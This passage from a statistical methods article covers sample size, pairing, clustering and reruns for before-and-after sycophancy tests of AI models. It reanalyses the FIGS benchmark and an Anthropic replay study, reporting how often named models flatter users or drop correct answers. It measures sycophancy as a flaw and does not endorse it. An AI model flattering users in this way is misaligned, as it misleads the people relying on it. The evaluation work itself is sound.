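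The size of the drop depends on how the failure probabilities vary. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution describes many benchmarks well, meaning that most questions are answered correctly either nearly always or almost never. The table applies this distribution and some simpler ones to scenarios that failed once.

| Old version's failure probabilities | Overall failure rate | Failure rate when the selected scenarios run again |
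|---|---|---|
| Each scenario always fails or never fails | any | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Wang's U-shaped pattern | 10% | 55% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 10% in every scenario | 10% | 10% |

Mistakes by the judge add to the problem. If the judge wrongly fails a good conversation, that scenario enters the test as a past failure and will probably pass next time, whichever version the developer runs.

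The remedy is to rerun the old version on the selected scenarios and use only the reruns as the baseline. In the evenly spread case, that baseline is a 67% failure rate, and averaging one rerun with the run that selected the scenarios would raise it to 83%. If the new version fails 50% of the selected scenarios, the failure rate has fallen 17 points from 67%, not 50 points from 100%. The comparison with the reruns is unbiased for the selected set, and the usual paired methods apply to it.

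An improvement measured on past failures may not hold in ordinary use. For example, if the old version's failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, and the new version fails half the time in every scenario, both versions fail 50% of the time overall. On the scenarios that the old version failed, the failure rate falls from 67% to 50%. On those that it passed, the rate rises from 33% to 50%, but the developer doesn't see this because those scenarios are not in the test. From past failures alone, the developer can learn whether a change helps where the old version was weak, but not what it does elsewhere. To measure the effect in ordinary use, the developer also has to test a random sample of past passes and weight the two groups by their shares of ordinary conversations.

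### Removing scenarios that never change

Developers can also select scenarios to save money. Pairs with matching verdicts drop out of McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose verdicts are unlikely to change. They tried this on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Over ten runs with some randomness, the original model got 5,604 questions right every time or wrong every time. They report that removing these left 6,807 questions, although subtraction gives 6,428. Both counts are a little over half the original number.

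The shorter test kept 2,116 of the full set's 2,472 changed verdicts (86%) for one compressed version of the model, and 1,662 of 1,864 (89%) for another. The selection does not cause regression to the mean here, because the comparison used separate runs of the original model, not the ten runs used to choose the questions.

Trimming changes the population that the result describes. In the 200-scenario example, removing 90 scenarios with matching verdicts would raise the fall in the failure rate from 9 points to 16. Kübler and colleagues accept that the removed questions matter for interpreting the actual accuracy. Dividing the net number of fixed scenarios by the original 200 would recover the 9 points, but only if the removed scenarios would have shown no net change.

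That assumption is riskier for sycophancy than for compression. Compression mostly adds small disturbances, which tend to change the answers to questions that the model was already answering inconsistently. A new system prompt is meant to fix scenarios that the old version fails every time, and trimming would remove those. It would also remove scenarios that the old version always passes, where a badly worded prompt could cause new failures. A developer who needs a smaller test could keep all the consistent failures and a random sample of the consistent passes, then weight the sampled passes to represent the ones left out.

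## How many scenarios, turns and reruns to plan for

A developer can also use the standard-error formulas before running a test to work out how large it needs to be. The calculation starts from the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose a new system prompt is worth launching only if it lowers the failure rate by at least 9 percentage points. The test then needs enough scenarios to detect a 9-point fall with reasonable power, usually 80%. At 80% power, the test would still miss a real 9-point fall one time in five.

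### Sample size for McNemar's test

Suppose each conversation gets one verdict. Let d be the true fall in the failure rate, ψ the discordant share and n the number of scenarios. If the two versions were equally good, the standard error of the estimated fall would be √(ψ/n), so McNemar's test finds a significant improvement when the estimate exceeds

1.96 × √(ψ/n).

If the true fall is d, the estimates vary around d with a slightly smaller standard error, √[(ψ − d²)/n]. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the average. The test therefore has 80% power when

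d = 1.96 × √(ψ/n) + 0.84 × √[(ψ − d²)/n].

Solving for n gives

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²)]² / d².

Connor published this formula in 1987. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual entry for a widely used statistics package, builds its sample-size command on it.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed. n is also almost proportional to the discordant share. The table below applies the formula to a fall from 40% to 31%.

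| Discordant share | Scenarios fixed | Scenarios newly broken | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.5% | 1.5% | 114 |
| 21% | 15% | 6% | 202 |
| 40% | 24.5% | 15.5% | 386 |

An unpaired test of the same two rates needs about 443 scenarios for each version, or 886 different scenarios in total. With pairing and a discordant share of 21%, the developer writes 202 scenarios and runs each one on both versions. Raising the power to 90% would increase the 202 scenarios to 269.

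Many developers have a fixed set of scenarios, which limits the differences they can detect. At a discordant share of 21%, the minimum detectable difference is about 20 percentage points with 40 scenarios, 13 with 100, 9 with 200 and 4.5 with 800. With 40 scenarios, the minimum is close to the whole discordant share, so for an improvement to be detectable, the new version would have to fix about 20% of the scenarios and break almost none.

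The formula is also least reliable for tests of that size, because it ignores chance variation in the number of discordant pairs. With 40 scenarios, the developer would expect about eight discordant pairs, but there is a 13% chance of fewer than six, and the exact test cannot reach significance with so few. The documentation for SAS, another statistics package, describes a more accurate method, which calculates the power for every possible number of discordant pairs and then averages the results, weighted by how likely each number is.

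Connor's formula is one of several approximations. According to *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, they differ mainly in the variance they assume when the two versions are not equally good. SAS describes Connor's as slightly conservative, meaning that it tends to overestimate the number of pairs needed, while Miettinen's is usually more accurate but can underestimate it. The choice of test can matter more than the choice of formula, because the exact test needs noticeably more pairs. In Fagerland and colleagues' calculations, the mid-p test needed at most three more pairs than the chi-square test.

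### When only the failure rates are known

Before a test, a developer often has a rough idea of the two failure rates but not of the discordant share. The rates still set limits on it. The share is smallest when the new version breaks nothing, which makes it equal to the difference between the rates. It is largest when no scenario fails under both versions, which makes it equal to their sum. For rates of 40% and 31%, the discordant share must therefore lie between 9% and 71%, and the test needs between 85 and 686 scenarios. (If the rates add up to more than 100%, some scenarios must fail under both versions, and the upper limit is 200% minus the sum.)

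The top of this range is unrealistic because it would require the new version to pass every scenario that the old one failed. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, the discordant share would be 46% and the test would need 446 scenarios. Two versions of one model tend to fail the same scenarios, so 46% is a sensible upper limit for planning.

A correlation between the verdicts narrows the range further. If p is the old failure rate, q the new one and r the correlation, Stata's formula for the share of scenarios that the new version fixes is

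p(1 − q) − r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

Subtracting p − q from the share the change fixes gives the share it breaks. In the running example, a correlation of r = 0.56 gives the 15% fixed and 6% newly broken. In Stata's example of 100 pairs with rates of 53% and 43%, power rises with r, from 35% at 0.2 to 51% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.8.

*Some Practical Considerations and a Crude Formula for Estimating Sample Size for McNemar's Test* offers a version simple enough to remember:

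n = 16p(1 − p)(1 − r) / d².

Setting p to the average of the two failure rates gives about 200 scenarios for the running example, almost the same number as from Connor's formula.

Wang's measurements suggest a starting value for the discordant share when no correlation is available. Across many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference between two models of similar ability was close to p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, when each model answered once. For a failure rate of 40%, this suggests a discordant share of about 24% and a test of about 230 scenarios. Wang explains the pattern by assuming that both models have the same chance of success on each question, which implies that an unchanged model run twice would also give different verdicts on about 24% of scenarios. Planning for 12% therefore requires evidence that the model is more consistent than this. However, sycophancy verdicts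 could be more or less consistent than the benchmark answers.

### What planning software calculates

Software can overestimate how many scenarios a paired test needs. The *evalci* library compares models with paired tests, but its closed-form power function uses an approximation for two unrelated proportions. For rates of 40% and 31%, such a formula gives about 440 scenarios, more than twice the number a paired test needs when 21% of pairs are discordant. A developer who relied on it might abandon a worthwhile test as too expensive.

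*evalci* also has a simulation option with a setting for the share of items whose difficulty links the two models' results. The paper calls this setting a simplification and advises readers to treat it as indicative. The R function in *Power Analysis for McNemar's Exact Test (Paired Proportions)* takes the probabilities of the two kinds of discordant pair, as Stata does, and offers both exact and approximate calculations. Neither *evalci* nor the R function has an input for the within-scenario correlation, so a developer who scores every turn must adjust for it separately.

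### How many turns to score

For a test that scores every turn, the simplest adjustment multiplies the number of independent pairs by the design effect and divides by the number of turns per scenario, m:

scenarios needed = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m,

where ρ is the within-scenario correlation. The next table assumes a 9-point fall in the average failure rate per turn, a discordant share of 21% among turn pairs and a within-scenario correlation of 0.4.

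| Turns per scenario | Scenarios needed | Turn pairs to score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 202 |
| 2 | 141 | 282 |
| 5 | 105 | 525 |
| 10 | 93 | 930 |
| 25 | 86 | 2,150 |

Using five turns per scenario instead of one nearly halves the number of scenarios needed. Going from five turns to 25 reduces it by only another 19 and quadruples the number of turn pairs to score. At this correlation, a scenario never provides more information than 2.5 independent turn pairs, so the test needs at least 81 scenarios however long the conversations are.

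A developer choosing between scoring each turn and giving each conversation one verdict needs a separate calculation for each. A 9-point fall per turn could correspond to a much larger or smaller fall in the share of conversations with any failure, and the discordant share would differ too. These figures therefore do not show that scoring each turn is always better than giving one verdict.

In medical statistics, Nam (2011) also finds, in *Power and sample size requirements for non-inferiority in studies comparing two matched proportions*, that power depends primarily on the number of clusters and secondarily on their size. Nam's formulas give the number of clusters needed for a chosen cluster size, or the reverse.

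*Sample size and power for McNemar's test with clustered data* (Gonen, 2004) derives two approximations for planning a clustered McNemar test and shows through simulations that they are accurate. It applies them to a study of positron emission tomography (PET) scans for detecting colorectal cancer that has spread, and examines how much the required sample size changes with the planning assumptions. *Assessment of Sample Size and Power for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data* (McCarthy, 2007) gives detailed worked examples. If the developer plans to use one of the clustered tests, these methods are a better basis for choosing the sample size than the simple multiplication above.

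The cheapest number of turns depends on what scenarios cost. Let c_s be the cost of writing and checking one scenario, and c_t the cost of generating and judging one turn pair. The total cost is then proportional to

(c_s + m × c_t) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

The first factor is the cost of each scenario with its turns, and the second is proportional to the number of scenarios needed. After multiplying out, only two terms depend on m: c_s(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as conversations get longer, and c_tρm, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of turns is

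m = √[(c_s / c_t) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a scenario costs 20 times as much as a turn pair and the correlation is 0.4, the best number of turns per scenario is 5.5. Using three or ten turns would cost only about 6% more for the same precision, but using one would cost about 62% more. If a language model can write a scenario for no more than the cost of a turn pair, the best number falls to about 1.2, and the money is better spent on new scenarios than on more turns.

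The number of turns should not depend on cost alone, because sycophancy tends to appear after repeated pressure and a one-turn test could miss the behaviour the developer wants to fix. Later turns do cost more than early ones, since the model has to process the whole conversation so far.

### How many reruns to buy

Reruns reduce a different part of the error. Miller's sample-size formula separates the variance between questions from the variance between runs. In the notation of the previous section, where τ² is the variance of the true improvement across scenarios, ω² the variance from one pair of runs to the next and R the number of runs of each version, it becomes

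scenarios needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + ω²/R) / d².

Once ω²/R is much smaller than τ², more reruns are a waste of money.

In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, and increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The example mistakenly uses a between-question variance of 1/9, but the correlation and variances that Miller assumes imply 1/12. With that correction, the difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so reruns help slightly more than in the published figures. Even unlimited reruns would only reduce it to 5.7 points. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions rests on a calculation, affected by the same mistake, that 969 are needed to detect a 3-point difference. The corrected number is about 730.

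The same formula works for sycophancy scenarios. The previous section's example had five turns per conversation, a τ² of about 0.04 and an ω² of about 0.065. To detect a 9-point fall, the developer would need these numbers:

| Runs of each version | Scenarios needed | Conversations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 204 |
| 2 | 71 | 284 |
| 4 | 55 | 440 |
| 10 | 46 | 920 |

The first row has 102 scenarios rather than 105 because Miller's formula uses one standard error throughout, while Connor's uses a slightly larger one for the significance threshold. A paired t-test on scenario averages needs about two more scenarios than the table gives because the variance has to be estimated.

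New scenarios are the best use of a fixed number of conversations, but reruns make sense when scenarios take a lot of work to write. If writing a scenario takes four times as much work as running it once on both versions, two or three runs per scenario keep the total work lowest. Reruns can also reduce the number of scenarios needed more than longer conversations do. One ten-turn run and two five-turn runs produce the same number of replies per scenario, but the first design needs 90 scenarios and the second needs 71. This is because a chance concession the model makes early in a run carries over to the later turns, while a rerun starts afresh.

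The two versions can have different numbers of reruns, because Miller's full formula divides each model's run-to-run variance by that model's number of runs. A developer who compares several new prompts with one old prompt can therefore run the old one more often and reuse those conversations in every comparison.

Wang measured how much reruns help on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half of them needed a gap of about 12 points for a p-value below 0.05 without pairing or averaging over reruns. Pairing or averaging alone reduced the gap to 8 points, and both together reduced it to between 2 and 4. A true difference exactly equal to one of these thresholds would reach significance only half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

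Averaging over runs helped more when the models were closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The standard error from the choice of questions was about one sixth of the standard error from rerunning. At that ratio, averaging 36 runs of the benchmark would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its one-run size. In the actual comparison, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

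A before-and-after sycophancy test also compares closely related models, but its τ² could be much larger than that of two similar training runs, in which case reruns would help less. Wang did not adjust for clusters of related questions, which could also change how much reruns help.

The developer has to estimate τ² from reruns. The variance of the scenarios' average improvements overestimates τ², because with few reruns it still contains run-to-run noise. Subtracting the estimated ω²/R corrects this. Wang tested the correction on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question. Without it, estimates of the between-question variance were typically off by about 70% of the true value, even with 2,000 questions, because adding questions does not remove the bias.

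Averaging reruns also rules out McNemar's test, so the developer should plan for a paired t-test or a sign-flip test. A majority vote would turn the averages back into passes and failures and allow McNemar's test, but it would change what the test measures. If the old version fails a scenario 45% of the time and the new one 5% of the time, a majority vote over many runs would record a pass for both and hide the improvement.

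Wang warns that if one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 61%, averaging over enough reruns will make that 1-point difference statistically significant. The developer still has to decide whether such a small difference matters.

### Planning from a pilot

Developers usually get these inputs from a pilot, a small version of the test that they run first. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit Diagnosis* shows the method and its risks. The researchers ran a pilot with 30 patients before comparing four models. A specialised model, Qiyuan 3.0.1, diagnosed 72% correctly and GPT-5.1 diagnosed 54%, and the two models disagreed on 11 patients. The researchers therefore planned to detect an 18-point difference. They used a stricter significance threshold to allow for six comparisons between models, and their software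 calculated a minimum of 156 patients.

The inputs are inconsistent. Of the 11 discordant patients, Qiyuan was right about seven and the other model about four, a difference of 10 percentage points, not 18. With a 10-point difference and the same discordant share, Connor's formula gives about 440 patients. The share fixed minus the share broken must equal the difference between the two rates, so checking this would have caught the inconsistency.

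The pilot was also too small to estimate the discordant share precisely. Eleven out of 30 is 37%, but a 95% interval runs from 22% to 54%. The required sample size varies almost in proportion to this share, so developers should calculate the sample size for several plausible values of it.

*Evaluating Multimodal Vision Frontier Models for Grading Neuroforaminal Stenosis on Lumbar Spine MRIs* reports how the number of scans required changes with the correlation within each scan. Each spinal scan provided ten openings for the model to grade, and the researchers needed the equivalent of 150 independent ones. They assumed a correlation of 0.25, which required about 49 scans. Correlations from 0.10 to 0.30 would require 29 to 56. In the sycophancy example with five turns, correlations from 0.2 to 0.6 would require 73 to 137 scenarios.

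A pilot gives a poor estimate of the size of the improvement, because developers are more likely to go on to a full test when the pilot looks promising, and some pilots look promising only by chance. The plan should use the smallest improvement worth detecting, and take only the discordant share and the correlations from the pilot.

The developer can start the pilot before a new prompt exists by running the old version twice on 30 or 40 scenarios to estimate how often verdicts change by chance. Partway through the full test, the developer can also count the discordant pairs and add scenarios if there are too few. This does not bias the result as long as nobody looks at which version did better, because McNemar's test treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed.

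### Simulating the test

Formulas become unreliable when a test has few scenarios, stops conversations at the first failure or uses a mixed-effects model. Simulation can handle all of these:

1. Give each artificial scenario its own failure probability under the old version, using a pilot or a plausible distribution, such as Wang's U-shaped one.
2. Give each scenario its own response to the change, with an average equal to the smallest improvement worth detecting.
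3. Generate the conversations turn by turn. Let a failure at one turn raise the probability of failure at the next, and include the planned reruns, the stopping rule and the judge's likely mistakes.
4. Analyse the artificial data with exactly the method planned for the real data.
5. Repeat the process a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The developer can then change the numbers of scenarios, turns and reruns until the power is high enough at an acceptable cost.

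The simulation should also include a case in which the average improvement is zero but individual scenarios still respond differently. About 5% of the simulated results should then be significant. If 15% are, the planned analysis produces too many false positives and its apparent power can't be trusted. In a logistic model, an average effect of zero in log-odds is generally not zero in percentage points, so the developer may have to adjust the settings to make the percentage-point average zero.

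A simulation can replace a simple formula, but it still requires assumptions. If a developer assumes that a prompt helps equally everywhere, the answer will be optimistic however many times the program runs. It is worth repeating the simulation assuming that responses vary more.

### Several outcomes

A comparison often measures several outcomes, such as whether a new prompt reduces flattery, stops the model from abandoning correct answers and leaves its tone unchanged. Each additional significance test adds another chance of a false positive.

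The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For three outcomes, this raises the multiplier in Connor's formula from 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of scenarios in the running example from 202 to 269. For six outcomes, the example needs 311. Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg's method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, rather than the chance of any false finding.

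*evalci* offers both of these and applies them to every comparison it runs, not just the ones the analyst chooses to report. Its paper reanalyses published scores for nine models, which form 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The calculation treated the scores as unpaired because the answers to individual questions were not public, so a paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

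By naming one main outcome in advance, a developer can avoid collecting much of the extra data needed to test several outcomes. The other measurements can then help explain the result without each having to support its own claim of success.

### Showing that a fix did no harm

Some outcomes should stay the same after a prompt change. A prompt that tells a model to stand its ground may also make it reject corrections from users who are right. The developer would want to run scenarios with such users and show that the model does not reject their corrections much more often than before.

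An ordinary test cannot show that any increase in failures is within acceptable limits, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small to detect a larger increase. A non-inferiority test can show this. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest increase in failures that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true increase is at least that large, and the developer rejects it if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is below the margin.

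Suppose the user is right in 200 scenarios, and the new prompt fixes eight of them and breaks ten. Failures rise by 1 point, and the interval extends to an increase of 5.2 points, so the results don't rule out a 5-point increase, even though the p-value of 0.64 from McNemar's test might look reassuring. With 400 scenarios and the same proportions, the interval would end at 3.9 points and the prompt would pass.

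If the two versions are truly equal, the number of scenarios needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ / margin².

At a discordant share of 9%, a 5-point margin requires 283 scenarios and a 3-point margin requires 785. If the new version is really 1 point worse, the 5-point margin requires about 440, because the true difference is then only 4 points from the margin.

An interval such as Tango's is safer than the simple one in the example above, especially when there are few discordant pairs. Nam (1997), in *Establishing equivalence of 2 treatments and sample-size requirements in matched-pairs design*, found that an earlier test, which divides the difference by its estimated standard error, too often declared treatments equivalent when they were not.

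Clustering affects these tests as it does others, and Rutterford and colleagues apply the standard design effect to equivalence trials. With five turns per scenario and a correlation of 0.4, a test with a 5-point margin that would need 283 independent pairs needs 147 scenarios. This again assumes that the margin and the discordant share refer to turns.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* combined several of these steps. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points in advance for both sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). They used one-sided tests at the 2.5% level after Holm's correction, with Obuchowski's variance to account for clustering. They planned to test whether the AI arm was better only after showing it was non-inferior, so that step needed no further correction.

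The margin deserves as much thought as the sample size. If the old version resists 6% of users who are right, a 5-point margin would allow that rate to almost double. A developer could then truthfully report non-inferiority for a model that many users would find noticeably worse.

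## How published sycophancy comparisons were analysed

Published comparisons of sycophancy report anything from paired tests with full tables to a single percentage. *FIGS* is one of the most fully reported. Pulipaka and colleagues ran eight models on the same 500 scenarios, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a "factual" prompt that told them to put accuracy first. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages and the model replied to each.

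The judge gives every transcript two scores from 1 to 4, each set by the worst turn, and a score of 2 or more is a failure. One score measures sycophancy, and the other, which Pulipaka and colleagues call calibrated validation, measures how the model treats the user as a person. A model fails on validation if it ignores or misrepresents a fear or hurt that the user has described, or overrides the user's decision. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 target sycophancy and 110 target validation.

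Each conversation has one verdict per score. The scenario is the unit of analysis, so the 2,500 replies each model wrote under each prompt do not inflate the sample size. For each model, an exact McNemar test compares the verdicts under the two prompts. The table shows failure rates before and after the prompt change, with p-values for validation.

| Model | Sycophancy (390 scenarios) | Validation (110 scenarios) | p | Validation (all 500) | p |
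|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 0.30 | 5.2% → 12.4% | <0.0001 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 41.8% | <0.0001 | 3.6% → 33.0% | <0.0001 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% → 16.2% | 5.5% → 8.2% | 0.55 | 3.8% → 8.4% | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8% → 7.2% | 0.9% → 25.5% | <0.0001 | 2.2% → 22.6% | <0.0001 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% → 0.8% | 26.4% → 40.0% | 0.04 | 26.4% → 37.8% | <0.0001 |
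| Kimi K3 | 59.7% → 22.3% | 4.5% → 9.1% | 0.27 | 5.2% → 5.4% | 1.00 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% → 3.1% | 0.9% → 15.5% | <0.001 | 1.6% → 16.8% | <0.0001 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% → 7.3% | 1.8% → 12.8% | 0.004 | 1.8% → 10.7% | <0.0001 |

Sycophancy fell in all eight models, with every published p-value below 10⁻²³. GPT-6-Astra had the smallest fall, from 107 failures to 12. If 10⁻²³ is the tightest power-of-ten bound on its p-value, only one paired table fits these results, with 100 scenarios changing from fail to pass under the factual prompt and five changing from pass to fail. For that table, the fall is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 29.

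The pass/fail verdicts understate the improvement. Across the eight models, conversations with a sycophancy score of 3 or 4 fell from 464 to 19, and nearly all the remaining failures were mild.

### Sample size and side effects

The factual prompt also made models colder. On the 110 validation scenarios, failures increased in all eight models, significantly in five. On all 500 scenarios, the increase was significant in seven.

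Sample size explains much of the difference. On the 110 scenarios, DeepSeek's validation failures rose from 6 to 11, with a p-value of 0.30, which is possible only if ten scenarios began failing and five stopped failing. The 95% interval for the change, from a 2-point fall to an 11-point rise, includes the 7-point rise on all 500. For GLM, the p-values imply that about 10% of pairs were discordant in both sets. At that share, a test with 110 scenarios would detect a 4.6-point rise only about a third of the time, and 80% power would require about 370 scenarios.

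The two sets also measure slightly different things. Most of the 500 scenarios were written to provoke sycophancy, so their validation scores show whether models become cold in the same conversations where they stop flattering users. The 110 scenarios show how models respond when users disclose something that needs acknowledging. Kimi K3's failures rose by 4.5 points on the 110 scenarios and fell by 1 point on the other 390, although both changes could be due to chance.

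Kimi's overall result is more informative than its p-value of 1.00 suggests, because it rules out a rise in failures as large as most other models had, at least for this mix of scenarios. Its failures went from 26 to 27 out of 500. Even if no scenario failed under both prompts, which would make the discordant share as large as possible, the upper end of the 95% interval would be a 3.1-point rise.

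After Holm's correction for testing eight models, Grok's p-value of 0.04 on the 110 scenarios is no longer significant, which leaves four models with significant results instead of five. All seven results on the 500 scenarios remain significant.

### Shared archetypes, reruns and judges

The tests treat scenarios as independent, but the scenarios have common origins. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write each scenario from an archetype, a one-line sketch of a situation, such as a user who cites praise or effort as evidence of quality. They used 13 archetypes for the sycophancy scenarios and six for the validation scenarios. The changes measured in scenarios with the same archetype may therefore be correlated.

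Clustering by archetype would hardly affect the sycophancy results. With about 30 scenarios per archetype and a correlation of 0.1 between their differences, the design effect would be 3.9. GPT-6-Astra's standard error would double from 2.3 to 4.6 points, and its fall would still be more than five standard errors from zero.

Some validation results are more fragile. Claude Fable 5.1's 11-point rise has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 18 scenarios per archetype and the same correlation, the standard error would be 5.8 points. The rise would be 1.9 standard errors from zero, short of the roughly 2.6 needed for significance in a test with six clusters.

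This correction matters only if the result is meant to apply to other kinds of situation, and six archetypes would be a very small sample of those. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the archetypes as loose inspiration for the scenarios, many of which depart from them.

The factual prompt is also only one possible accuracy prompt, so Pulipaka and colleagues tried two others with four of the models, on 100 scenarios of each type. A three-sentence prompt significantly increased validation failures in three of the four models, and a longer prompt that explicitly allowed warmth did so in two. Both prompts reduced sycophancy in all four. Both effects therefore occur with more than one wording, but their size depends on the wording.

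Each main result comes from a single run of each scenario under each prompt. To see how much verdicts vary by chance, Pulipaka and colleagues ran each of three models three times on a subset of 200 scenarios, with nothing changed between runs. Depending on the model, 49% to 62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict all three times. Any two runs disagreed on 29% of sycophancy scenarios and 23% of validation scenarios.

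These disagreements went in both directions, which is why the overall failure rates moved so little. The factual prompt gave GPT-6-Astra a similar discordant share of 27%, but its verdicts split 100 to five. (GPT-6-Astra was not one of the three models in the rerun test, so this comparison is rough.)

Wang's rule of thumb, based on benchmarks with correct answers, predicts that two runs of these three models would disagree on about 24% of sycophancy scenarios. The actual figure in the reruns was 29%, which suggests that sycophancy verdicts are somewhat noisier. If 29% of scenarios change verdict, detecting a fall from 40% to 31% takes about 280 scenarios, compared with 202 if 21% change.

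Much of this noise comes from the simulated user. A second language model compared pairs of transcripts from the same scenario and attributed 69% of the divergences to the simulated user, 21% to the model under test and 10% to both. Replacing the simulated user with a fixed script would remove the largest source of variation.

The choice of user simulator can also change the size of a side effect. Pulipaka and colleagues replaced their usual simulator with a stronger one, GPT-6-Astra, on 100 validation scenarios with the factual prompt. DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 17% to 42%, because the stronger simulator's messages repeated vulnerable feelings across turns and included requests for blunt verdicts on people. Sycophancy rates barely changed. DeepSeek's non-significant rise on the 110 scenarios could therefore reflect an undemanding simulated user as well as a small sample.

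Changing the judge can be just as misleading. In a replication of another benchmark, *SycEval*, Pulipaka and colleagues had two models grade the same 400 exchanges. GPT-4o flagged 93 as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40. GPT-4o alone flagged 64 and Gemini alone flagged 11, which gives a McNemar p-value of about 10⁻⁹. A developer who upgraded the judge between the before and after tests could find a large, highly significant improvement even though the model had not changed.

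The main *FIGS* comparisons avoid this because one judge scores both prompts. The judge's score matched a human's exactly in 63% of held-out sycophancy transcripts and was within one point in 86%. The judge's errors mostly add noise if they are equally common under both prompts. They would bias the comparison if, for example, the judge scored short, plain replies as cold even when they acknowledged the user's feelings.

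### A prompt tuned for both scores

Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote an "optimal" prompt that keeps the rules about evidence but asks for proportionate warmth. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more in each of the four models they tested, and validation failures on the 110 scenarios did not change significantly in any of them.

That does not show the prompt had no effect on validation, because there were so few failures that the test had little power. GPT-6-Astra, for example, went from one failure in 110 to none. A Wilson interval for none out of 110 reaches 3.4%, so the data are compatible with a true failure rate with the prompt several times the original 0.9%. If the prompt raised the rate from 1% to 4%, the expected number of discordant pairs would be only about five, too few for an exact test to reach significance.

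The larger set suggests that there was a beneficial effect. On all 500 scenarios, DeepSeek's validation failures fell from 26 to 12. The p-value is at most 0.034 however much the two sets of failures overlap, before any correction for testing four models. Validation failures also fell for the other three models.

The fall in sycophancy was much less uniform than the main results suggest. Because the judge gives both scores to every transcript, we can compare sycophancy failures in the two sets of scenarios:

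| Model | Sycophancy in the 390 sycophancy scenarios | Sycophancy in the 110 validation scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% → 18.7% | 37.3% → 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 24.9% | 65.5% → 47.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% → 28.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% → 8.2% | 14.5% → 14.5% |

Three of the four models hardly improved on the validation scenarios. Even in an unpaired calculation, the two falls differ by about three standard errors or more for every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps a prompt that encourages warmth makes it harder to disagree with someone who has just disclosed something painful. Whatever the cause, the prompt's effect varies between types of scenario, and a statistical model with only a random intercept leaves out that variation.

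Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the optimal prompt by hand against their own scoring rules and present its results as an example of what targeted prompting can achieve on *FIGS*. A p-value cannot account for that tuning. A developer who rewrites a prompt until it scores well needs new scenarios for the final test, and preferably a different judge.

### Anthropic's replay of sycophantic conversations

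*FIGS* uses invented users. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic replayed real sycophantic conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. It graded only the new reply, so each conversation provided one verdict per model.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and that sycophancy also fell in other subjects. Its chart shows a separate Wilson interval for each model, and the caption calls the reductions significant. The text does not give the number of conversations or how often the two models got different verdicts.

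The number of conversations a paired test needs depends on both the difference between the two models' sycophancy rates and the discordant share, which is the proportion of conversations where only one model is sycophantic. Suppose the old model were sycophantic in 10.7% of conversations and the new one in 4.8%, a drop of slightly more than half. The discordant share must then lie between 5.9% and 15.5%. Connor's formula gives 131 conversations for 80% power at the lower limit and 348 at the upper. If the verdicts on the two models were unrelated, the test would need 324.

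Wilson intervals suit a single failure rate, especially a low one, but comparing two of them is an insensitive way to compare two models on the same conversations. If failures fell from 32 to 14 in 300 conversations, the intervals would be 7.7% to 14.7% and 2.8% to 7.7%, which almost touch. If the new model had passed 24 conversations that the old one failed, and failed six that the old one passed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.001. Readers who looked for a gap between the intervals might doubt a result that the paired test strongly supports.

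The opposite mistake is less likely, because a paired test will usually be significant when two separate 95% intervals do not overlap, provided that the conversations are independent. They may not be if some users shared several conversations. Anthropic avoided that problem in its survey of ordinary use by keeping unique users, which reduced the sample from 1 million conversations to about 639,000.

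Comparing new replies from both models keeps regression to the mean from being mistaken for an improvement, but selecting past failures still limits what the test can show. If many of the stored failures came from Opus 4.6, the test would overrepresent that model's particular weaknesses and make its successor look better than it would in ordinary conversations. People who press a feedback button may also differ from other users.

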